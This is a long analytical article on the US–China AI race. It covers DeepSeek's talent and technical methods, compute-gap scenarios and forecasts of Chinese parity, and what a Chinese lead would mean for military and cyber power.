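If Chinese labs already have researchers and methods as good as the Americans', compute is the main thing they lack, and more of it should take them to the frontier. Most of the public evidence about their talent and methods comes from DeepSeek, which credits its researchers by name and explains its methods in detail, whereas the leading American labs now keep most of their methods secret.

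### DeepSeek's researchers

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced where the people credited in DeepSeek's first five papers had studied or worked, using OpenAlex, an open database of research publications. In June 2026, Zegart and Johnston published an update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, that added the papers on DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4.

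| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Careers entirely in China | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

More than half of DeepSeek's researchers had no recorded affiliation outside China, so people can learn to do this work without American training. The core team may be more international, since only ten of the 31 people who contributed to all seven papers had spent their whole careers in China.

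The data contain some odd entries, probably because OpenAlex merged different people with the same name, which happens easily when Chinese names are written in Latin letters. The data list Boston Children's Hospital among the American employers of DeepSeek's authors in 2025, and show another author spending eight years at UCLA and Optica, an optics society. Zegart and Johnston also list Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's chief executive, among those who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although his known career has been in China. Such mistakes mostly add foreign employers and citations, so the true share of purely Chinese careers may be higher than the table shows.

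In the update, 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and a long stay in the United States did not make people more likely to settle there. The sample includes only people who worked on DeepSeek's papers, so it would leave out a Chinese researcher who moved to California and joined Google. These figures therefore do not measure how many Chinese researchers return.

Zegart and Johnston also dispute the popular picture of DeepSeek's staff as young and untested. In early 2025 the median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, not far below the 338 for the median author credited on OpenAI's o1 model. The averages were further apart, at roughly 1,000 and 4,400, because OpenAI had more very highly cited researchers. DeepSeek's median later jumped, partly because other researchers quickly began to cite its 2025 papers. Citations are also a poor measure of who can keep a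 large training run going.

National figures also show China narrowing the gap with the United States in highly cited AI research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits American institutions with 46 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024 and Chinese ones with 41. In 2021 the figures were 64 and 33.

### Migration, pay and travel limits

The United States attracts far fewer AI researchers than it used to. By Stanford HAI's count, the number who moved there minus the number who left fell from a peak of 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. The institute's summary, *Inside the AI Index* (2026), reports that arrivals have fallen 89% since 2017 and 80% in the last year.

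These figures provide little information about China, because the dataset covers only talent outside the country. The flow is also small compared with the 220,520 AI authors and inventors already in the United States. If the chart's 12-month rolling averages are averages of monthly numbers, even the peak is fewer than 4,000 people a year, or under 2% of that total. The decline will therefore take years to shrink the American talent pool noticeably, although losing a few dozen exceptional people could matter sooner.

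American companies can offer much higher pay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have much smaller revenues and could hardly match many such offers in cash, though shares in a fast-growing start-up may make up some of the difference.

China has made it harder for its AI experts to leave. Leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Similar limits have long applied to senior officials and to state executives with access to secrets, as Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) notes. By late September, the immediate families of some AI and chipmaking executives also needed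 approval, even for short trips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, links the policy to Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots. Beijing blocked that deal in April.

Border rules that took effect on 15 September allow the government to stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. The Cyberspace Administration of China said the border rules do not target ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

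The limits keep today's experts in China, but they could reduce the number of future experts there. Bloomberg suggests that people with global ambitions may leave early in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission. Researchers already abroad may also hesitate to go home if they might not be able to leave again. That would be a loss, because the 80 DeepSeek authors with American experience are the most highly cited group in the Hoover data.

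### Mixture-of-experts models and low precision

In an ordinary language model, every parameter helps to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead divides much of each layer into many small networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses only 49 billion of them, or 3%, for each token.

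DeepSeek pretrained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that took about 10²⁵ operations. A model that used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token would have needed 33 times as many. The real saving is smaller, because such a model could match V4 Pro's performance with fewer parameters.

If DeepSeek's chips ran at a quarter of an H800's peak speed, pretraining V4 Pro took about 11 million chip-hours, which would cost $16 million to $32 million to rent. On paper, DeepSeek's whole fleet could have finished the run in about five days. The rental estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, experiments and failed runs. If pretraining used the same share of research compute as final runs did at Z.ai and MiniMax, the total compute cost would be between $70 million and $260 million. Such estimates can differ widely. Zegart and Johnston cite experts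 who put the true compute cost of the earlier V3 model near half a billion dollars, about 90 times what DeepSeek reported for the final run. The higher figure probably includes the price of buying the chips.

DeepSeek has also tried to make training more stable, which should reduce the number of failed runs. Information in V4 passes from layer to layer along several parallel paths, and each layer mixes them. In earlier such designs, the mixing could amplify a signal a little at every layer. A gain of 10% per layer would make the signal about 300 times as strong after 60 layers, and training would break down. DeepSeek therefore requires the table of mixing weights to contain no negative numbers and each of its rows and columns to add up to one. Each path then receives a weighted average of the signals, so the mixing cannot amplify them.

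Mixture-of-experts models reduce arithmetic but not memory use, because the system must keep every expert loaded in case the router selects it. At 16 bits per parameter, V4 Pro's parameters take up 3.2 terabytes, the combined memory of 40 H100s. This is a drawback for China, where high-bandwidth memory is the scarcest component.

DeepSeek's answer is to use less precise numbers. It had already done most of V3's training arithmetic in 8 bits, which is twice as fast as 16 bits on an H800. For V4 it stores the experts in 4 bits, so each parameter can take only 16 values. Rounding this coarse would normally damage a model, so DeepSeek applies it during the later stages of training, and the model adapts to it. If all the parameters were in this format, they would fit on ten H100s instead of 40. Current chips do the mixed 4-bit and 8-bit calculations no faster than 8-bit ones, so for now the format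 saves only memory and the time it takes to read it. DeepSeek estimates that future hardware could do these calculations a third more efficiently.

### Compressed attention

Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it. The model stores a record of every earlier token and uses all of these records each time it generates a new token. In a text of a million tokens, each new token requires up to a million comparisons, and the records take up a lot of memory. AI agents, which may work on a task for hours, produce texts of this length.

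V4 alternates between two types of layer, which shorten the records in different ways. One type merges small groups of neighbouring tokens into single entries and reads only the most relevant ones. The other merges much larger groups but reads every entry. If the groups contain 4 and 128 tokens, a million tokens become 250,000 entries in the first type of layer and about 7,800 in the second. A search that takes little compute might then select 1,000 of the 250,000. Both types also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since the exact wording of the last few sentences often matters.

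DeepSeek compared the new models with its own V3.2 on texts of a million tokens:

| Model | Operations per token, relative to V3.2 | Memory for records, relative to V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | 27% | 10% |
| V4 Flash | 10% | 7% |

With a tenth of the records, the same memory can hold ten times as many long conversations. The method also helps with training, because the model has to generate very long texts during reinforcement learning. However, these are DeepSeek's estimates for the most favourable case. With short texts, attention accounts for little of the work, and V4 Pro could need more operations than V3.2 because it has more active parameters. The figures also do not compare V4 with American models.

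DeepSeek has worked on this problem for years. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) traces the work back to DeepSeek-V2, which saved memory by storing a compact summary of each token. DeepSeek went further in September 2026. Its new model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), uses a second version of compressed attention in 38 of its 40 layers. These methods are good evidence that DeepSeek can innovate, because a lab cannot work out a rival's attention mechanism from the answers the rival's model gives. Even so, DeepSeek judged V4 Pro to be about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

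### Does scarcity make labs efficient?

Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs found more efficient methods because they had less compute, while American labs at first put more compute into inefficient ones. Burke credits the Chinese methods with reducing the computing resources attention needs about tenfold. DeepSeek's figures support a reduction of that size in V4 Pro's memory use on very long texts, but the number of operations fell less than fourfold.

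The labs' results only partly fit the argument that scarcity made them efficient. If it did, the labs with the fewest chips should use them best. DeepSeek, which has a tenth of the compute of ByteDance's Seed, is a good example. But Z.ai is short of chips too, and it was well behind Moonshot in the autumn of 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro uses many more tokens than comparable models, although Burke calls the American labs "token hogs". DeepSeek also developed its early methods on chips nearly as good as anyone's, though it had fewer of them.

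Rich labs have strong reasons to save compute too. A method that cut costs by a fifth would have saved OpenAI $1 billion of its $5 billion research budget in 2024, but only $43 million of the $216 million that Z.ai spent in a year. If the method costs both labs about the same to develop, it is a much better investment for OpenAI. Scarcity gives a stronger incentive when a lab cannot buy more chips at any price, because the lab can then grow only by making better use of the chips it has. Scarcity probably affects which problems engineers work on more than how good they are at solving them. DeepSeek, for example, has focused on memory, which China lacks.

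American labs also use many of the same methods. Google researchers helped develop modern mixture-of-experts models in 2017, and Google has said that Gemini 1.5, released in 2024, was one. In August 2025, eight months before V4, OpenAI released an open-weight model that uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token and stores its expert weights in roughly 4 bits each. Nobody outside the American labs knows how efficient their best closed models are, because the labs publish less than they used to. Companies contributed to 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications from 2022 but only six of the 100 from 2024.

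Prices offer an indirect comparison. Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the American price. But those tasks may not need a frontier model, so a cheaper American one might handle them too. In the US government's tests, V4 Pro was usually cheaper than a small OpenAI model of similar ability. This suggests Chinese methods are close to the best American ones, but not several times better.

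### What more chips would do to these gains

DeepSeek's methods would still work with more chips. A fleet ten times as large would run the same compressed attention, so the gains from hardware and from efficiency would multiply. The search for further savings might suffer, because engineers with plenty of chips have less reason to spend months reducing memory use. But they could run the large experiments that show which ideas still work at scale, and those could lead to bigger improvements than the search for savings has.

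More chips would also bring problems that Chinese labs have had less practice solving. In a training run on 100,000 chips, some hardware is nearly always failing, and the software has to keep the run going. American engineers have learned to handle these failures by running clusters of that size. Chinese labs could probably learn this too, or hire people who have, but their first runs on a much larger cluster might waste a good deal of its computing time.

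DeepSeek's published methods also give Chinese labs no lasting edge, since engineers at OpenAI can read the V4 report as easily as engineers at Moonshot can. DeepSeek plans to scale up V4.1-Flash's architecture and both stages of training together, so it does not seem to regard efficiency as a substitute for scale.

### Many labs with few chips

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) argues that China's strength is its number of capable companies, because others can take over if one or two fail. Gul sees the American frontier as a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and names 15 Chinese companies that develop their own models.

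Strong models can also come from unexpected companies. Meituan, a food delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, having trained it entirely on Chinese chips. Later that month, it was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose between models. Popularity there depends partly on price, so the ranking does not show that LongCat was near the frontier. DeepSeek had been unable to complete a training run on Huawei chips, but with so many companies trying, another one succeeded on Chinese hardware.

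Having more labs raises the chance that at least one will make a major discovery. If each lab has a 10% chance in a given year, the chance of at least one discovery is 27% with three labs and 65% with ten. But a lab with few chips can test fewer ideas, so its own chance is probably lower.

Chinese labs get more out of their researchers because they publish so much. DeepSeek, for example, trained V4 with Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters that speeds up training. Researchers in the United States published Muon in 2024, and DeepSeek adopted it after Moonshot showed in 2025 that it works for large models. Moonshot, in turn, had based Kimi K2's design largely on DeepSeek-V3. Each lab can thus skip experiments that another has already run. This sharing helps American labs too, so it does more to help weaker Chinese labs catch up with the best one than to put the best one ahead of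 its American rivals.

The labs also duplicate a lot of work. By June 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi had all released models with more than a trillion parameters (Chang 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*). Each runs its own pretraining and experiments, using chips from an already small supply.

Splitting its chips among several developers could put China several months further behind. The five Chinese developers with the most compute have about 650,000 B300e between them, nearly half as much as the average leading American developer. If they pooled their compute, that American developer would have about 2 times as much as the largest Chinese lab, whereas today it has 10 times as much as the average of the five. If compute grows fivefold and software improves tenfold each year, the simple formula for the lag then gives a little over two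 months instead of seven.

In practice, pooling would achieve less than that because the chips are of different types and many are used to serve customers. A merged lab would also depend on one team's judgement about which ideas to pursue. Seed's large chip fleet has not put it ahead of Moonshot.

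## Forecasts of parity and overtaking

The time a Chinese lab would need to match its American rivals' compute depends on the starting ratio and the two growth rates:

T = ln R ÷ (ln gC − ln gU)

R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, gC and gU are the factors by which Chinese and American compute grow each year, and T is the number of years until the ratio reaches one. The ratio shrinks by a factor of gC ÷ gU each year. If R is 10 and American compute triples every year, Chinese compute would catch up in 8 years if it grew fourfold a year and in 3.3 years if it grew sixfold. It would never catch up if it grew threefold or less.

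If their compute grew fourfold a year against the leader's threefold, ByteDance's Seed (a ratio of 4) would need nearly five years to reach parity, and DeepSeek (a ratio of 39) nearly 13. Sixfold growth would cut DeepSeek's time to about five years. A lasting twofold efficiency advantage would cut the 8 years in the first example to 5.6.

The table applies the formula to four scenarios, all starting from a ratio of 10. The growth rates are rough guesses. The lag comes from the earlier formula and assumes that software improves tenfold a year. That formula puts today's lag at 8 months, which is longer than the measured lag, so the lag column is a better guide to the direction of change than to its size.

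| Scenario | US growth | Chinese growth | Ratio after 3 years | Lag after 3 years | Time to equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls tightened | 3× | 1.5× | 80 | 15 months | never |
| Present rules | 3× | 2× | 34 | 12 months | never |
| Chips sold freely | 3× | 4× | 4 | 5 months | 8 years |
| US build-out stalls, present rules | 1.2× | 2× | 2 | 4 months | 4.5 years |

If the United States tightened its controls, Chinese companies would have to rely almost entirely on chips made in China. The 1.1 million H100e that Chinese designers will produce in 2026 would increase the country's stock by about half. Under the present rules, smuggling, licensed imports and some rented capacity might add enough for the total to double. The compute gap with the United States would widen in both cases.

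Unrestricted sales would narrow the gap, but Chinese labs could hardly sustain fourfold growth for eight years, because in the eighth year they would have to buy more new compute than American labs with much less money. A more likely result, based on IFP's estimate for 2026, is that the United States would still gain up to four times as much new compute as China. If that continued, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would settle near 4.

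The compute gap closes fastest if the American build-out stalls and Chinese compute keeps doubling. American compute would then be about twice China's after three years, compared with about four times if China added the same amount of compute every year. Chinese compute may not keep doubling, because Huawei's output would hardly grow between 2026 and 2028 if it could use only Chinese memory.

### Trend lines

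Other forecasts extend past scores and ignore compute. In July 2026, scaling01 fitted curves to the scores of the best Chinese and American models. On the Artificial Analysis index, the two countries' curves cross in late 2027, and Moonshot's curve passes Anthropic's in February 2027. On the ECI, the Chinese and American curves never cross.

The crossing date is uncertain, and elsewhere in the same article scaling01 puts it in early 2027. The index also has a maximum of 100 points, and a leader that approaches the maximum slows down before its followers do. This doesn't fully explain the narrowing gap, because Moonshot and Z.ai had still improved faster at their peak after scaling01 corrected for it. A larger problem is that Artificial Analysis replaced the index in October, so nobody can simply continue the trend.

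The ECI forecast depends heavily on one company. Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, Z.ai 16.2, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. If those rates continued, Z.ai would eventually pass OpenAI but not Anthropic. Without Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's rate falls to 18.1, so that one model accounts for more than a quarter of the 25 points.

In one forecast, scaling01 predicted that Moonshot would take 7 to 10.6 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro six and a half months after that announcement, and in AISI's cyber tests the model performed about as well as the later Mythos 5. If it is equally strong in other fields, Moonshot matched Mythos Preview slightly sooner than scaling01 predicted.

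Short trends are even less reliable. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese models were 6% behind the American ones on leading benchmarks in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Its analysts called this a trend and not a fluke. If the gap had kept shrinking by three points a month, it would have closed in August, but Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported that the best American systems were still ahead that month. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (孙, 2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. Like Arena's ratings, these percentages depend on the scale and are a poor measure of the distance to parity.

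### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for the competition in 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, the lead is growing, and Chinese labs do not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States has left the loopholes open or loosened its controls, and Chinese models are "only a few months behind". The introduction also mentions China "even overtaking America", but the second scenario does not include this.

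Anthropic gives no probabilities and does not calculate how many months of lead a compute advantage would give. It cites a study in which stronger restrictions give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. If compute grows threefold a year and software progress is tenfold a year, the lag formula converts that advantage into a lead of 8 or 9 months. A 12-month lead would require a 30-fold advantage, and a 24-month lead would require a 900-fold one.

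Anthropic's range therefore depends on more than a fixed compute ratio. The ratio could keep rising. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's output falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. In the table's first scenario, the ratio reaches 40 after two years, which gives a lead of 13 months. Slower copying could also lengthen the lead. If new methods took a year to reach Chinese labs, an 11-fold compute advantage would give a lead of nearly 17 months. Anthropic also expects models that do AI research to turn a compute advantage into better algorithms. A lead of 12 months by 2028 is plausible if several of these happen together, but 24 months would require an extreme combination.

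The second scenario is close to the situation in 2026, when the best Chinese models were also a few months behind. It is in effect a forecast that the gap will persist unless policy changes. Washington has since moved towards the first scenario by restricting remote access to chips, but that rule took effect only in November, too late to affect any model already released. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from the policies it recommends.

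### Analysts for and against a Chinese lead

Recorded Future (2025), a company that analyses security threats, compared China and the United States on funding, regulation, talent, adoption, models and compute. It judged that China was unlikely to "sustainably surpass" the United States by 2030, the year by which Beijing aims to lead the world in AI. That wording allows for a short Chinese lead.

Bloomberg Intelligence seems to disagree. In October 2026 it forecast that China would lead in eight of 17 key industries, including large language models, by the end of 2030, according to 凤凰网's *彭博行业研究：到2030年中国将在8个关键行业领先，包括AI大语言模型* (2026). But it also said that American models may stay slightly ahead at the frontier and that neither country is likely to dominate. It attributes China's advantage to software optimisation and cheap AI. A country could lead in this sense, by supplying most of the world's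 everyday AI, without reaching parity as defined here.

A scholar at the University of Hong Kong argued that China's energy supply and industrial uses of AI could erode the American lead (Chow (2026), in *US AI lead vulnerable to China amid ‘structural challenges’*). Industrial use could bring in money and data, but the energy argument is weaker while chips are so scarce.

### Odds from lab leaders and traders

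On 10 January 2026, several of China's leading AI researchers met at a summit in Beijing hosted by Tsinghua University and Z.ai. The moderator asked a panel how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the odds at 20% and called this "already very optimistic", according to the translated transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

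Reports of Lin's estimate differ. Liu quotes Lin as saying "Below 20 percent" in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) reports odds of less than 20% that a Chinese company would leapfrog OpenAI or Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs. That is narrower than taking the lead, which a company could also do through better engineering or more chips. ChinaTalk's transcript, although shortened, is the best version because it has Lin giving 20% in direct reply to the moderator.

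Lin's main reason was compute. American labs had perhaps 10 to 100 times as much, by Lin's estimate, and put a huge amount of it into research on next-generation models. Alibaba used most of its compute to serve customers. Lin also thought Americans were more willing to take risks, though younger Chinese researchers were catching up in this.

Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tencent, thought the chance of a Chinese lead was "quite high" but gave no number. Yao argued that Chinese teams quickly copy and improve whatever others have shown to be possible, as they did with electric cars. But to take the lead, Yao thought, China would need a breakthrough in lithography, better software for its chips, a stronger market for business AI and more people willing to try unproven ideas.

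Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned at the same event that the gap "might still be widening". China's successes were mostly in open-weight models, while the best American models were closed, so comparing only open models made China look stronger than it was. Six months later, after the release of Kimi K3, most measures showed a narrower gap.

Executives have reasons to sound confident in public, and Lin remarked that one wasn't supposed to "pour cold water" on such an occasion. That makes the 20% forecast more credible. But Chinese labs also want more chips and government support, and a modest forecast helps them ask for both.

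Traders on the prediction market Polymarket were more pessimistic about a shorter period. In May 2026 they saw about an 8% chance that a Chinese company would have the best AI model at the end of the year, according to Orrery's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?*. Arena's ratings, which measure users' preferences, decide the bet. The market was tiny, with about $11,000 available for trading and no trades in the previous 24 hours. The price also predates K3, so it is weak evidence of the odds after July.

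### How earlier forecasts turned out

Chinese labs have mostly reached a given level sooner than forecasters expected. Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts in late 2022 thought the United States was at least three years ahead. Since 2023, Chinese labs have lagged by an average of seven months.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, 136 people gave an average 83% chance of yes to *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), which resolved yes on 28 May 2024. A related question, *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), was about a training run with roughly a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Its 13 forecasters expected one in July 2024, and it also resolved on 28 May. The shared date suggests that the same model settled both questions, in which case "frontier"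 meant something much weaker than it does here. Forecasters gave 81% to a third question, *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (Metaculus), which also resolved yes.

In autumn 2024, the consensus in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024) was that a Chinese model had a 24% chance of ranking among the top three on Arena within a year. One participant put the chance at 4%. DeepSeek released R1 a few months later. Stanford HAI reports that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top of performance rankings several times since then, so a Chinese model almost certainly reached the top three in that time.

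Predictions of full parity have done worse. RAND's forecast of parity in 2025 did not come true on the ECI. Omaar (2024) wrote in *How Innovative Is China in AI?* that it was "only a matter of time" before China caught up with or even surpassed the United States, but gave no date, so the forecast can't be proved wrong.

In October 2025 the investor Nathan Benaich and colleagues predicted that "a Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard" within a year, according to Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025). K3's first place in Arena's web design contest might fit that wording, but State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* requires a model to hold first place in a broad ranking through routine updates. By that stricter standard, the prediction had not come true by mid-2026. No Chinese model had taken and held first place in Arena's overall ranking, and K3 came third on the Artificial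 Analysis index.

Forecasts of a widening gap, such as Egan's, have not done well either. Since 2023, predicting that China would stay several months behind would have been more accurate than predicting that the gap would widen or close. That prediction would fail if the compute ratio changed sharply, which the new American restrictions could cause.

### Taking the lead with less compute

A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute could still take the lead if it alone found a method that made each chip more than ten times as productive. Gains of this size are rare, but the switch to the Transformer brought one. If a Chinese lab found such a method, American labs would soon copy it and apply it to ten times as much compute, so China's lead would probably be narrow.

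ChinaTalk's transcript suggests why Chinese labs might struggle to find such methods. Yao said that Chinese researchers prefer problems that others have shown to be solvable, such as pretraining, to open ones such as long-term memory. Lin saw an opportunity in designing models and chips together. In 2021, Alibaba's chip team had asked Lin whether models would still be Transformers in three years, the time needed to develop a new chip. Lin could not say, and the opportunity passed, although models did still use Transformers three years later.

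CSIS sees similar possibilities in unusual hardware, such as chips that imitate the brain or use materials other than silicon. Today's methods suit Nvidia's chips partly because researchers developed them on those chips, so another combination of methods and chips might work as well. But these technologies are experimental, and a new kind of chip would still need factories, memory and software.

#### Pooling compute

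Beijing could also give one lab most of the country's best chips. It already has some means of doing this through the National Unified Computing Power Network, which it launched in 2022 with the aim of connecting 300 exaflops by 2025. By CSIS's conversion, that equals only about 75,000 H100s. A serious effort would have to draw on the whole national stock, which is still smaller than the average leading American developer's.

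Pooling might therefore bring a Chinese lab to parity with one American lab, or give it a narrow lead if it also had better ideas. CSIS adds that China might hide such a project, and that the United States might not learn of a major advance until one or two years later. Forecasts based on public models would not reflect that advance.

#### One field at a time

Chinese labs are much more likely to lead in one field than to lead overall, and they have already led in a few. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 ranked first worldwide in agentic coding on LiveBench, The Next Web reported. scaling01 found that K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently a chip runs a model. This skill is especially useful to a lab with few chips, because faster kernels let it run more experiments on the same hardware.

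Some of this specialisation is deliberate. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes it to shortages and to Beijing's priorities, which push developers towards goals other than building the most capable general model. Robotics may be one of them, since Bloomberg Intelligence says China already leads in producing humanoid robots. A lead in one field can have military or commercial value, but it would help China win the general race only if it also advanced AI research.

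#### American regulation or a pause

Chinese labs could catch up during a pause in American development, but it would have to be a long one. If the pause began just after a jump in the frontier like Mythos Preview, scaling01 estimates that Moonshot would need almost nine months to catch up. Chinese progress might also slow during the pause, because there would be no new American models to copy.

If rules delayed only the release of models, Chinese labs could take first place in public rankings while American labs kept using stronger models internally. scaling01 blamed the suspected delay of GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 on uncertainty about how the law would treat their cyber and biological capabilities, but that delay lasted only a few months.

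#### A financial slump

American labs depend on enormous investments that cheap Chinese models could make harder to recover. Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) argues that these models raise the risk of an AI bubble in the United States. It cites the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who moved much of his company's work to Moonshot's Kimi K2 because it performed better and cost far less. The forum post *Alibaba won the AI wars we just don't see it yet* predicts that after a crash customers will care more about cost, and that Alibaba's Qwen models will "march in nearly unopposed".

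That is a forecast about market share. A crash would not destroy the chips American companies already own, and new owners could buy them cheaply. In the table's last scenario, American growth falls to 20% a year, and the United States still has twice as much compute as China after three years. A slump could also spread to China, where start-ups such as Moonshot also rely on investors. ByteDance and Alibaba could more easily keep spending because they make large profits from other businesses.

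#### A Taiwan crisis

A blockade of Taiwan or a war there could cut off supply from TSMC's main factories, which make most of Nvidia's chips. Factories elsewhere, including TSMC's in Arizona, could replace only part of that supply at first. SMIC could keep making chips in China as long as it had spare parts for its foreign machines, but the United States and its allies would probably try to block shipments of those parts.

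The chips already in American data centres would still work during an interruption to supply. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, as Parrack estimates, and China has 2.8 million H100e, the American lead is about 22 million H100e. Chinese designers would need 20 years to produce that much at their 2026 rate, but Huawei alone would need about a year and a half at the rate in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030. A long interruption in the 2030s could therefore help China far more than one in 2027.

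## What a Chinese lead would mean for military and cyber power

If a Chinese lab had the best model in the world, China's armed forces would become stronger only once the state had gained access to the model, adapted it to a military task, tested it, trained people to use it and found enough chips to run as many copies as the task needs. Anthropic thinks a government could field a new ability in areas such as targeting or finding software flaws "in weeks, not years". That is plausible for hacking, which needs little beyond a model and a network connection, but much less plausible for weapons.

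### From a better model to a fielded system

The advantage in the field depends on the delays on both sides:

head start in the field = lead in models + rival's delay − own delay

The military value of a lead in AI models depends partly on how long each country takes to turn a finished model into a working military system. Suppose that Chinese models are four months ahead. If both countries' armed forces take two years to field a new model, China still fields its system four months earlier. But if China takes 26 months and the United States takes 20, the American system arrives two months before the Chinese one. These delays can differ by years between military programmes, so the difference will often matter more than a lead of a few months in models. In hacking, both delays may be only weeks, in which case China would keep almost all of its lead.

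The table gives rough judgements for four uses:

| Use | Main causes of delay | What remains of a lead of a few months |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and finding software flaws | Choosing targets, approving operations | Most of it |
| Intelligence analysis | Moving models onto classified networks, checking for errors | Some |
| Planning and command | Exercises, old computer systems, officers' distrust | Little |
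| Drones and other weapons | Hardware, safety tests, production | Almost nothing |

The largest models are also poorly suited to weapons. DeepSeek V4 Pro would need about ten H100s even with each parameter stored in 4 bits, far more than a small drone can carry. The drone has to run a smaller model or connect to the large one by radio, which an enemy can jam.

Military and cyber power also depends on how many copies of a model a country can run. Egan argues that the country with the most compute can both train advanced systems and deploy them at scale. Work such as reading intercepted messages or searching code for flaws is easy to divide among many copies, and the leading American developers have about six times as much memory bandwidth as the leading Chinese ones. A slightly better Chinese model might find flaws that no American model could, but American agencies could still search far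 more code if they had access to the American developers' chips.

### Access by the state

The Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic shows that a country can lead in AI while its armed forces are in dispute with one of the leading labs. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defence work.

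In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Pentagon can buy from other American labs, so it has not lost access to the frontier as a whole, but a dispute like this can easily outlast one lab's lead over the next.

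Beijing has more direct means of getting what it wants. China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a Chinese lab would have little chance of challenging the army in court. The army can download open-weight models without a lab's help, but so can every other army, so a lead built on open weights would not give China's army exclusive access. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers with military ties had built on Llama, an American open-weight model from Meta.

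### First access in cyber

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented example of the advantage of first access. When AISI tested it in April 2026, it became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and the security firm CrowdStrike among the participants.

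By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. These figures come from the company that sells the model, but it would have little reason to invent the delays it also reports. Finding flaws now took less time than verifying them, telling the software's makers and writing fixes, which people still had to do. A hospital or power company might then take months more to install a fix. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organisations in June, after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government.

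Claude Mythos was the only model at its level for about a month at most. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a second American model then reached a similar level. Kimi K3 succeeded once on the same network, in July.

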